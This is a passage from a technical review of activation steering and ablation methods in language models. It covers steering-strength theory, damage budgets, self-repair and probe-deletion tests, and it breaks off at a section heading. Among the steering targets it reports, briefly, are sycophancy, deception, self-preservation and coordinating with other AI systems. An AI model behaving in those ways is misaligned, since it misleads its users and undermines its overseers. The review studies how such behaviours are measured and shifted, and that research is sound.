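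The probability of "happy" peaks at about 45% near α = 3.4, then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. By α = 8 it is 1.6%, lower than without steering. Someone who tracked only this token at α = 8 would conclude that the vector suppresses happiness.

The combined probability of the target tokens keeps rising, because every one of them has a higher M than any other token. It follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off near 100%. The curve isn't perfectly symmetrical, since the highest-M tokens make up more and more of the total. Other concepts can behave differently. If a concept has none of the highest-M or lowest-M tokens, its probability falls to zero at very large α in either direction. (The paper's text describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but the formula in its theorem gives zero.)

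### Damage at small and large strengths

Steering also changes how well the model predicts ordinary text. The theory measures this with cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next. For small α it rises by approximately

½ · α² · (variance of M over next tokens, averaged over contexts)

The damage, measured as the increase in cross-entropy, has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at its lowest cross-entropy. Doubling a small coefficient therefore roughly doubles the change in a token's probability but quadruples the damage. For such a model, a sufficiently weak push does little damage compared with its effect.

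Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance, in the sense of how well the model predicts the text it was trained on. Steering can still improve a particular task, as the math results above show.

At very large α, the logits in the simplified model grow without limit, so all the probability ends up on the tokens with the highest M and the cross-entropy keeps rising. But in a real transformer, the final normalization stops the logits from growing. The output settles into the fixed distribution described earlier, which no longer depends on the prompt, and the cross-entropy levels off.

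### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, using 12 concepts that included joy, evil and mathematics. In most experiments they added a difference-in-means vector at every prompt token in a middle layer.

Most of the tokens the researchers plotted rose in probability and then fell as α increased, while a few dominated at large α. They plotted only the eight tokens with the highest probability at α = 200, so the plots don't show how common this pattern is across the vocabulary. The tokens that dominated had the highest log-odds when the researchers steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered intermediate layers. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, had the predicted U shape around α = 0 and leveled off at both extremes.

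The evidence for the sigmoid is weaker. The researchers sampled completions of 12 prompts and used another model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge whether each expressed the concept. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false" in their additional experiments. The curves were less regular for early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. For evil in Gemma 3 1B, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of that rise. In other cases, punctuation displaced the concept's words over part of the coefficient range.

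### Using the theory to choose a strength

The theory leads to a two-step rule for choosing α. The first step is to find the largest α at which the output has not clearly degenerated. Output has degenerated when a few tokens have nearly all the probability or when it stops depending on the prompt. The second step is to search below that value for the α that expresses the concept most while keeping the damage under a chosen limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy. To check whether the output still depends on the prompt, a researcher can steer the model on two unrelated prompts and compare the next-token distributions. If the KL divergence between them is close to zero, the prompt no longer affects the output.

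One coefficient α may not suit every prompt, because the α at which a token's probability peaks depends on its starting probability and on the alternative tokens in that context. The average curve for 50 prompts can therefore be broad and low even if each prompt's curve has a sharp peak.

The assumptions also leave out much of what makes null results hard to interpret. Real contexts mix concepts, and behaviors such as refusal don't correspond to fixed groups of tokens. The simplified model has no later layers, so it has no activation plateaus or self-repair, and a push starts to work immediately. Every target token also has a positive M by assumption, so the direction is always correct. The theory therefore describes only how a correct direction should behave and doesn't help determine whether a null result comes from an incorrect one.

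### Inverted-U curves

Researchers often find that a behavior peaks at a moderate steering strength and then declines, whereas in the theory the target concept becomes steadily more likely as the coefficient grows. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, writing styles, deception and imitations of public figures. They added difference-in-means vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

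As the coefficient increased, trait scores generally rose, peaked at low to moderate values, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the highest coefficients. A minority of behaviors, mostly style and formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Imitations of public figures did worst and lost quality early.

Scoring probably explains part of the difference from the sigmoid. The judge in the eleven-model study accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a string of repeated joyful words would count as joy. The judge in Bas and Novak's study used a separate rubric for each trait, and a broken answer is unlikely to score well on a rubric for extraversion. A model can therefore use more of a concept's words even as the behavior gets harder to recognize.

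Bas and Novak also found that vectors computed from more examples could be applied at higher coefficients before output quality collapsed. They attribute this to less noise in the vectors. But the vectors also became shorter as the sample grew, so the same coefficient changed the activations less. Repeating the sweep with vectors of equal length would show how much of the benefit comes from a better direction.

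### Three ways a curve can change shape

The measured behavior can fall even when the text stays coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen distinguish a steady response, a breakdown of the text and a switch to a different coherent behavior. They steered individual sparse autoencoder features and counted certain words and phrases in the answers.

As the coefficient on one feature in Qwen3-1.7B increased, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1,000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at 500, then fell slightly to 91.7% at 1,000. Another feature's curve looked like an inverted U. Its share fell to 1.4% at 1,000 because the output had broken down, with 88.9% of answers consisting of repeated words or nonsense.

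Without steering, 97.2% of Gemma-2-2B's answers included a disclaimer about being an AI, and 5.6% used a collective "we". When one feature was steered with a coefficient of −200, disclaimers fell to 61.1% and every answer used "we", while the text stayed about as varied as normal. A researcher who counted only disclaimers would have recorded a partial suppression and missed the larger change, the switch to "we". Similarly, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* describes Qwen2.5 models that began to produce Chinese words for the target emotion at higher strengths, which a search for English words would miss.

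Simple checks for broken text can also fail. A standard detector of loops and very short outputs flagged none of the answers produced by steering one Qwen feature at a coefficient of 500. Yet the answers had less than half their normal variety of words, and only 12 of 96 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The detector looked for a single word repeated many times in a row, so it missed repeated phrases. Researchers should compare the variety of words with that in unsteered answers to the same prompts, and read a sample of the text at every coefficient.

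### Setting a limit on damage

The researcher can use the curves for behavior and damage to choose an operating point, which is a layer and a strength. The strongest setting is often a poor choice. In *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of steering a model's values in conversation, raising the coefficient from 4 to 5 in Llama-8B barely changed the measured effect in one condition, from −0.33 to −0.35, but cut the coherence score from 28.5 to 11.6. The damage began at different coefficients in the three models tested.

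*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) chose the setting with the highest honesty or compassion score among those that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. With a fixed coefficient in Llama-3.3-70B, performance fell sharply after small changes in layer or strength. If two settings do about equally well, the one whose neighbors on the grid also do well is therefore safer. The paper's fixed-coefficient settings also lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks, even though they had met the coherence requirement.

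A fluent answer doesn't show that the model has kept its other abilities. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.30 between the coherence and accuracy of individual answers in two Llama models. Incoherent answers can reveal severe damage, but researchers need separate tests of knowledge and reasoning to detect damage that leaves answers coherent.

Comparing steering methods at equal coherence is more informative than comparing them at equal coefficients. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a binary search for the coefficient that brings coherence close to a chosen target, then estimates each method's effect at exactly that target. The search works only if coherence falls steadily as the coefficient increases, so it's worth checking this with a coarse sweep first.

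### How many settings survive a new test

A setting chosen because it did well on one set of questions may do worse on another. Raj tested this for seven behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The behaviors were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, self-preservation, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems.

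Raj first chose a layer for each behavior by scanning every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1 to find where the results for the two signs differed most. Raj then tested the nine layers around that point at nine coefficients from −2 to 2, and selected the layer with the largest combined effect in the two directions. The selected layers were 35% to 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, and 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Raj did not use benchmarks for other abilities to choose the layers, so different layers might have allowed more steering with the same damage to those abilities.

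With the layer fixed, Raj chose the coefficient with the largest behavioral effect that kept losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (commonsense completions) within a set limit. Raj repeated this for limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to stay within the limit on all three benchmarks. If no other coefficient qualified, Raj chose zero. Four models, seven behaviors and two directions gave 56 cases for each limit. Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions without adjusting them.

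| Budget | Cases with a nonzero setting | Behavioral effect held up | Stayed within budget | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioral effects were reliable. Across the 109 distinct settings, the average gain in two-way probability was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. The capability limit was the main obstacle, especially at the smallest budget.

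Raj acknowledges that some settings that fail the 1-point budget may not cause real damage. Suppose steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, with equal numbers of gains and losses. Accuracy stays the same, but the setting fails because the confidence interval extends to about −1.1 points. Testing against such a small budget requires a larger benchmark.

Staying within the budget also doesn't protect abilities that the benchmarks don't measure. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. This estimate is noisy because Raj used only 64 problems, and 14 of the 56 individual declines were statistically clear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%.

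### From two-way choices to open-ended answers

The settings worked less well when the models wrote full answers. Raj gave each model 24 prompts for each of three behaviors, and a judge model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the answers showed the behavior. These are the averages across the four models at the 3-point settings.

| Behavior | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
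| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed only sycophancy as intended in both directions. It could reduce refusal but not increase it, and steering in either direction slightly increased hallucination. Raj did not compare the judge's ratings with human ratings. The judge's ratings also excluded some of the clearest failures. In Llama 3.1, 7 of the 24 answers steered against refusal and 5 of the 24 steered toward hallucination never finished, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Raj removed each of these answers, along with the matching answers from the other two conditions.

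The earlier example suggests that transfer was weak partly because Raj selected settings by their two-way probability but generated the answers greedily. An average gain of 0.125 is easy to detect in a two-way choice, but a similar gain that raises a token's probability from 2% to 14% leaves the greedy choice unchanged. A longer answer also lets the model express the behavior in many ways that the two options don't cover.

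### When the usable window is empty

Sometimes no strength works, because the text starts to break down before the behavior changes. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) steered along the output vectors of single MLP neurons. For each vector, Liu looked for the strength at which the behavior changes and the strength at which the text collapses. There is a usable window only if the first is lower. Liu notes that this condition is close to a definition, so its usefulness comes from the measurements.

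In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along one neuron's vector made the model multiply when the prompt asked it to add. It began to multiply at an η of about 0.31, and its output started to collapse at about 1.1. A sweep that ended at η = 0.2 would have missed this effect. (Liu reports the cosine between the stream and the vector, converted here to η.) The answers were numbers, so the result didn't depend on a judge.

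Other behaviors needed stronger pushes. Refusal reached half its full effect at an η of about 0.5, and one neuron that made a model call simple sums impossible needed about 0.75. In seven of the eight models tested, random neurons' vectors caused a collapse at an average η of 1.4 to 1.8, well above these strengths. In Gemma-3-4B, the collapse came at 0.31, below the strength that refusal required. Nearly all of the norm of this model's stream lies along a single dimension, so a push that is small compared with the whole stream can overwhelm the other dimensions.

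Liu found two other reasons for an empty window. In the last tenth of Qwen's layers, some neurons' vectors had no effect on the behavior at any strength that left the text coherent, probably because too few layers remained to act on the change. In Gemma, the normalization after the MLP limited how far a neuron's activation could turn the stream, however high Liu set it. Adding the vector directly to the stream would bypass this limit, but Gemma would still collapse early.

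The windows may be narrower than reported, because Liu counted text as collapsed only when fewer than 30% of its pairs of neighboring words were distinct, so text with a good deal of repetition could still pass. There is also no reliable way yet to predict an empty window without running the sweep. Liu's predictions were right for 11 of 15 new neurons, while always guessing that a window existed would have been right for 10.

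Whether a window is empty also depends on the measure and the budget. Raj found no acceptable nonzero coefficient in 32 of 56 cases at a budget of 1 point, but found at least one in every case at 5 points. In the example with the 4-logit gap, suppose the text breaks down at α = 6. No usable coefficient changes the greedy output, yet the target's two-way probability has risen from 1.8% to almost 27%. The window is empty for controlling the text, even though the rise in probability is clear evidence that the direction affects the model.

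A coarse sweep can also miss the coefficients that work. One neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B appeared only to damage the output when Liu set its activation to a fixed value. In a later sweep scaled to the residual stream's norm, a range of negative coefficients changed the behavior while the text remained coherent. If one strength has no effect and the next one tested breaks the text, the researcher should test several strengths between them, with both signs, before concluding that none works.

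## Ablation: how much a deletion removes

Directional ablation has no coefficient, so its strength depends on the size of each prompt's component along u. Deleting a component of 2 from a stream of norm 100 rotates the stream by only about 1.1 degrees. A steering test at η = 0.02 would seem too weak to interpret, but readers can mistake a deletion of the same size for the complete removal of a concept.

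Subtracting more than the component doesn't help, because that reverses the sign of the stream's component along u. A small angle doesn't prove that the test was weak, because deleting a component of 2 may still change the output if later parts of the model respond strongly along u. It is more useful to compare the size of the deletion with the difference that the property makes along u.

### A dose scale for ablation

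Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this comparison with pairs of prompts. Each prompt asks whether a statement is true or false, and the two statements in a pair differ only in the fact they assert. If a is the activation along a direction on one prompt and a' is the activation on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a')/2 and the contrast is Δ = a' − a. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

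λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = +1, the activation has its normal value. At λ = 0, it is halfway between its values on the two prompts, so it no longer favors either answer. At λ = −1, it has its value from the opposite prompt, which inverts the signal.

Ahmad and colleagues replace the activations of single neurons and other small components, but the formula needs only one number per prompt. For a direction in the residual stream, that number is h · u, and the replacement is

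h' = h + (v − h · u)u

which is ordinary deletion when v = 0.

Suppose a true statement has an activation of 0.2 and its false partner has 4.2. Then the midpoint m is 2.2, the difference Δ is 4, and setting the activation to zero gives λ = 2 × 2.2/4 = 1.1. The deletion slightly strengthens the signal instead of removing it, so a null result on this prompt is no evidence about whether the model uses the direction.

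On the false statement, Δ is −4 and the same deletion gives λ = −1.1, so it inverts the signal. Both prompts now have an activation of zero, so the direction no longer distinguishes them. Because zero is close to the normal value for a true statement, a model that relies on this direction will tend to treat both statements as true. A researcher who tests only true statements will therefore find no effect, even though the deletion may have a large effect on false ones.

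### Zero, mean and swapped values

The table shows what several replacement values do to this pair. It assumes that the average activation over the whole dataset is 2.6.

| Replacement | Change on true statement | λ on true statement | Change on false statement | λ on false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.2 | +1.1 | −4.2 | −1.1 |
| Dataset mean | +2.4 | −0.2 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| Midpoint of the pair | +2.0 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
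| Partner's value (swap) | +4.0 | −1 | −4.0 | −1 |

Mean ablation works well here, but its effect depends on which texts are averaged. If a share q of them belongs to the same class as the prompt, the average dose is 2q − 1, which is zero for a balanced set. If 90% of the texts are true statements, the average dose on a true statement is 0.8, so most of the signal remains.

Even with a balanced set, the dose can be far from zero on individual pairs, because the formula divides by the pair's contrast. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude, but a large dose doesn't necessarily change the activation much. If a pair has activations of 2.5 and 2.9, replacing the first with a mean of 2.2 gives λ = 2.5 but changes the activation by only 0.3. So researchers should report the change in the activation as well as λ.

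Resample ablation takes the replacement value from another prompt chosen at random. If half of the available prompts are true statements and half are false, the dose is close to +1 about half the time and close to −1 otherwise. The average dose is roughly zero, but few prompts receive a dose near zero. Results from only a few draws will therefore be noisy.

A swap always gives λ = −1. It moves the activation by the full contrast, twice as far as the midpoint does, to a value that the model produces on real text. However, a swap requires matched prompts, and it tests whether reversing the signal changes the answer, which is slightly different from testing whether the model can do without the signal. The natural replacement value for the second test is the midpoint when matched pairs are available and a balanced mean when they aren't.

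A researcher who measures only accuracy could miss much of an intervention's effect. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that carried much of the true-or-false verdict. Swapping those neurons' activations cut the combined logit margin for the correct answers by 53% to 57%. But in the three models for which the paper gives separate margins for true and false statements, the average margin still favored the correct answer for both kinds of statement.

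### Self-repair

A deletion can also remove a large contribution and barely change the output, because the contributions of other components change at the same time. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures this for attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the other 0.3, which changes elsewhere in the model have made up.

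The best-known case comes from GPT-2-small, which can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads are largely responsible for copying the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the logit margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Ablating the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

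Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of such text, replacing its output with one from unrelated text. Many heads showed partial self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. So researchers can't correct an ablation result by assuming that the model repairs a fixed percentage of the damage.

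### The part that normalization plays

Some self-repair needs no response from later heads or neurons at all. Removing a component that points partly along the stream makes the stream shorter, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If S and S' are the normalization's scale before and after the ablation, z is the original logit, and ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect, then with no other later changes

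Δz = (S/S' − 1)z + (S/S')ΔD

Suppose z is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets almost two-fifths of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda checked this ratio for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Only normalization could have caused this, since nothing else in the model comes after those heads.

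One paper on self-repair estimates that, across models, normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers after the head is deleted. Elsewhere the paper describes the figure as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. The researchers limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, and they regard the result as a rough indication.

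In directional ablation, normalization matters more when the deleted component is larger. Deleting a component of 2 from a stream of norm 100 shortens the stream to 99.98, so a logit of 10 rises by only about 0.002. Deleting a component of 20 shortens it to 97.98, which gives the 2% change in the example above. As a precaution, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization's scale at its original value.

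### Counterweights that were already active

Later neurons can also cause self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the input that makes the neuron subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair in the last MLP, but the neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

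Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way, and that the opposition is present before anyone ablates anything. They call a later component a counterweight if it opposes the original signal and a relay if it reinforces it. To measure a component's contribution, they give it the activation it would have on the partner prompt and record how far the margin for the correct answer falls. They then repeat the measurement at different doses of the original signal. For component r, they propose an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

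E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ_r is the response to the signal. A counterweight has a negative γ_r. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted own_r is −1.79 and the fitted γ_r is −1.16. The neuron's contribution is −2.95 in the unmodified model, −1.79 when the signal is removed and −0.63 when it is inverted. After an ablation, the neuron opposes the correct answer less because it receives less of the signal that it normally opposes. This looks like active compensation for the ablation.

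To test the law, Ahmad and colleagues selected 81 later components that promote or suppress words related to truth in the four models. For 68 of them, γ_r was reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, though this ratio may not hold for components selected in another way.

Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the contributions measured at +½ and −½, depending on the model. But these new doses lie between the fitted ones, so the test shows that the response is smooth, not necessarily that it is a straight line. A quadratic curve predicted the new measurements more accurately, although the curvature was small. Beyond λ = −1 the response leveled off and the law no longer held.

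The law also held for seven of the ten later heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the GPT-2-small example. All seven were counterweights, and five were known backups. An eighth head's response was curved, but it became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled another head it depended on.

Gong and colleagues call the backup heads dormant because these heads do little until the three main heads are removed. The researchers rank heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows after that removal. This ranking identifies the known backup heads much better than scores from the intact model do (0.94 against 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

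A head can look dormant and still follow the affine law. If own_r is 0.1 and γ_r is −0.1, the head contributes nothing in the unmodified model and 0.1 when the signal is removed. Gong and colleagues compare only two states, with and without the main heads, so their method can't distinguish a gradual response from a switch that turns on at some threshold. Measurements at intermediate doses can distinguish them, and they favor a gradual response in these heads. Ahmad and colleagues accept that true switches may exist elsewhere.

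They attribute far less to normalization than Rushing and Nanda do. In three example neurons, it explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and in half of the cases it would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. Rescaling multiplies by a positive number, so it also can't change a contribution's sign, yet the contributions of all three neurons changed sign at high enough doses.

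The two estimates are compatible because the 4.5% comes from swaps, which replace one activation with another and don't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector. Ahmad and colleagues say the figure doesn't apply to deletions, where they would still control for normalization.

Ablating a head correctly measures its total effect, including any counteracting response from later components. If a head adds 1 to the margin and a neuron that takes its output as input subtracts 0.7, the head's total contribution is 0.3. This total can be zero even when the head's output affects later neurons. A researcher can remove the counteracting response from the measurement by holding later components at their original outputs during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this with the heads their method had identified, the margin fell sharply.

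### Refitting the probe after a deletion

Deleting u removes everything along u, but the stream may carry the same information along other directions. Jiang checked for this by training a new probe on the activations after the deletion. If the deletion has removed the information, the new probe should fail.

Jiang trained small four-layer models on three tasks with exact answers: whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones, the running product of a series of permutations, and the current nesting depth of brackets. The models included transformers, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent architectures. After Jiang deleted the original probe's direction, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs. For a transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. The information also survived when Jiang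 deleted every direction that the original probe used to tell the classes apart.

Jiang explains this with a two-coordinate example. Let h = (y, y), where y is 0 or 1, and suppose the probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The original probe fails, but the deletion has removed no information, because a new probe can read y from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first coordinate and doesn't change if it uses the second.

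Deleting a single direction measures how much the model depends on that direction. Neither a large drop in task accuracy nor a drop near zero proves whether the model could do the task without the information. On the bracket task, deleting the probe's direction reduced a transformer's task accuracy by nearly a third, while a newly trained probe lost no accuracy. The drop was specific to that direction, since deleting random directions along which the activations varied about as much caused almost no loss.

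The choice of direction matters in the two-coordinate example. The difference in means is (1, 1), and deleting that direction leaves (0, 0) whatever y is. In general, deleting the difference between two class means makes the means equal, which leaves much less signal for a new linear probe to use. Jiang tested probe directions, so the results don't show that deleting a difference in means fails in the same way. Refitting a probe after the deletion would test this and takes little compute.

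Deleting the probe direction from the pretrained Mamba model mentioned earlier lowered parity accuracy by only 0.02%. That direction carried no more variance than a random one, so there was little to remove. When Jiang deleted a larger subspace, the model lost most of its accuracy.

The choice of layer can also mislead. In a small Mamba model trained on brackets, the probe had perfect accuracy at two layers, and the layer ranked best varied between training runs. Deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy by 12% to 14% at one of these layers but had no effect on it at the other. Jiang's rule is to use the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

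The layer where a probe does clearly best may still be the wrong one for a deletion test. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on brackets, the probe did best at the last of 24 layers, but deleting its direction there reduced performance by only 0.7 percentage points. The same kind of deletion four layers earlier reduced it by 46 points.

### Erasing a subspace

Jiang used iterative nullspace projection to remove more of the information. In this method, the researcher fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or the number of deletions reaches a limit. The researcher then deletes the subspace spanned by all these directions while the model runs.

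Deleting a subspace can remove a large part of the residual stream. A random subspace of k directions in a stream with d coordinates contains, on average, a share k/d of the stream's squared norm. Deleting 256 random directions out of 768 removes a component with about 58% of the stream's norm and turns the stream by about 35 degrees. Deleting 100 out of 128 turns it by about 62 degrees. Damage from a deletion this large is hard to interpret without a control, so Jiang also deleted random subspaces with the same number of directions.

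The table shows some of the results, averaged over four training runs. A loss of 100% means that accuracy fell to chance, and the figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

| Task and model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss with random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 66% (50%) | 95% ± 5 | 0% |
| Parity, small Mamba | 72 of 128 | 51% (50%) | 46% ± 40 | 0% |
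| Permutations, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 19% (17%) | 97% ± 1 | 4% |
| Brackets, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 31% (9%) | 93% ± 4 | 59% |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 54% (50%) | 71% ± 35 | 2% |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 64% (50%) | 89% ± 19 | 1% |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 42% (9%) | 92% ± 10 | 42% |

These results reverse the conclusions that single-direction deletion had suggested. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction had cost the small models between 0% and 4.9%, which made the information look irrelevant. Erasing the subspace cost at least 78% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. (An appendix to the paper reports larger losses from single directions on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the contrast may be smaller in some tests.)

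In most of these cases, however, Jiang erased the answer the model was about to give, at the last of the four layers. Only normalization and the output head come after that layer, so the model had to be using the information there, and the large losses are unsurprising. The near-zero losses from erasing single directions are more informative, because they show that the usual test can detect no effect even at a layer where the model certainly uses the information.

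The bracket task tests earlier layers, but deleting random subspaces there also does a lot of damage. Smaller deletions, of 32 directions, give a clearer comparison. The small transformer lost 83%, compared with 4% for a random subspace. The two Mamba versions lost 56% and 67%, compared with 3% and 1%. The evidence is weaker for the recurrent models, where deleting random subspaces caused losses of 14% and 28%.

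Erasure was often incomplete. In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs brought the probe down to chance within the limit of 256 directions. Jiang treats those losses as a lower bound on the loss that complete erasure would cause. The results also varied widely between training runs, so no single row of the table is a precise estimate. The random subspaces match the probe subspace only in the number of deleted directions, and the probe subspace may contain more of the stream's norm. Reporting the norm that each deletion removes would make the comparison fairer.

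In one training run of the small Mamba model, Jiang deleted 23 directions at the last layer. A new linear probe then scored 51.4% on parity, where chance is 50%, yet the model solved the task as well as before. Since the model still had to give parity as its answer after this layer, the information probably survived in a form that the linear probe couldn't read.

### Amnesic probing and the cost of deleting too much

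Jiang credits the basic test to Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They used iterative nullspace projection to remove grammatical information from BERT, an older model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with its accuracy after they deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for the final layer, where accuracy was 94% before any deletion.

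| Property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterward | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase accurately, but removing that information did no damage at this layer. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal, although six is a small sample. The last row is hard to interpret because the deletion removed nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's stream.

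As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the property after the deletion and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property can explain the drop. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of this experiment and compares three ways of choosing the directions. Mean projection subtracts the average of all other classes from the average of each class, so it deletes at most one direction per class. LEACE also uses the labels, and it provably removes all linear information about the property. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each deletion, with the result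 of deleting the same number of random directions in parentheses.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech (45 classes) | Part of speech (12 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 9% (5%) | 15% (5%) | 73% (90%) |
| Mean projection | 79% (94%) | 65% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| LEACE | 87% (94%) | 71% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

For two of the three properties, deleting random directions did more damage than iterative nullspace projection. With that method alone, the experiment would have provided no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Mean projection and LEACE deleted only 41 directions, compared with 779 projections for iterative nullspace projection, and their effects were clearly distinguishable from those of random deletion. Both still reduced the accuracy of new probes to close to or below that of always guessing the most common class.

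For a property with two classes, mean projection deletes a single direction, the ordinary difference in means. That makes it a sensible first choice, and a refitted probe can then check how much information remains. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also recommend starting with mean projection because it takes little compute, and using LEACE if the controls show a problem. They warn that outliers can distort the class means, so tokens with massive activations should stay out of the calculation.

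A probe that fails right after the deletion may succeed again later in the network. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information after each of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers that followed. The new probes were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. Later layers had made most of the information linearly readable again, perhaps from nonlinear traces that the deletion missed. To prevent this, a researcher can repeat the deletion after every later layer, but each deletion needs its own refitted probe and random control.

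Nonlinear traces are the hardest to rule out. Training a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, after the deletion can reveal some of them. But Jiang cites earlier work in which making a property undetectable to one kind of nonlinear probe did not stop another kind from detecting it. A deletion that doesn't reduce the model's performance therefore shows, at most, that the model can perform as well without the information in the form that the probes tested.

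## Directions that can be read but barely move the output

Sometimes a probe direction that seems to have no effect only needs to be applied more strongly. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tested a probe-guided direction in an OLMo model and found that adding or subtracting it at a strength of 4 had no statistically clear effect on the study's SOCIAL score. At a strength of 16, adding it raised the score by 24 points and subtracting it lowered the score by 18, both relative to a random direction. At 32, the score rose by 34 points and fell by 25. The study used only one random direction for comparison, but general damage to the model would not produce large effects of opposite sign.

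In other cases, a stronger push mostly does more harm. Shafran and Geva's theory helps tell these cases apart by splitting the effect of a push into three factors, which they call capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

### Deriving the three factors

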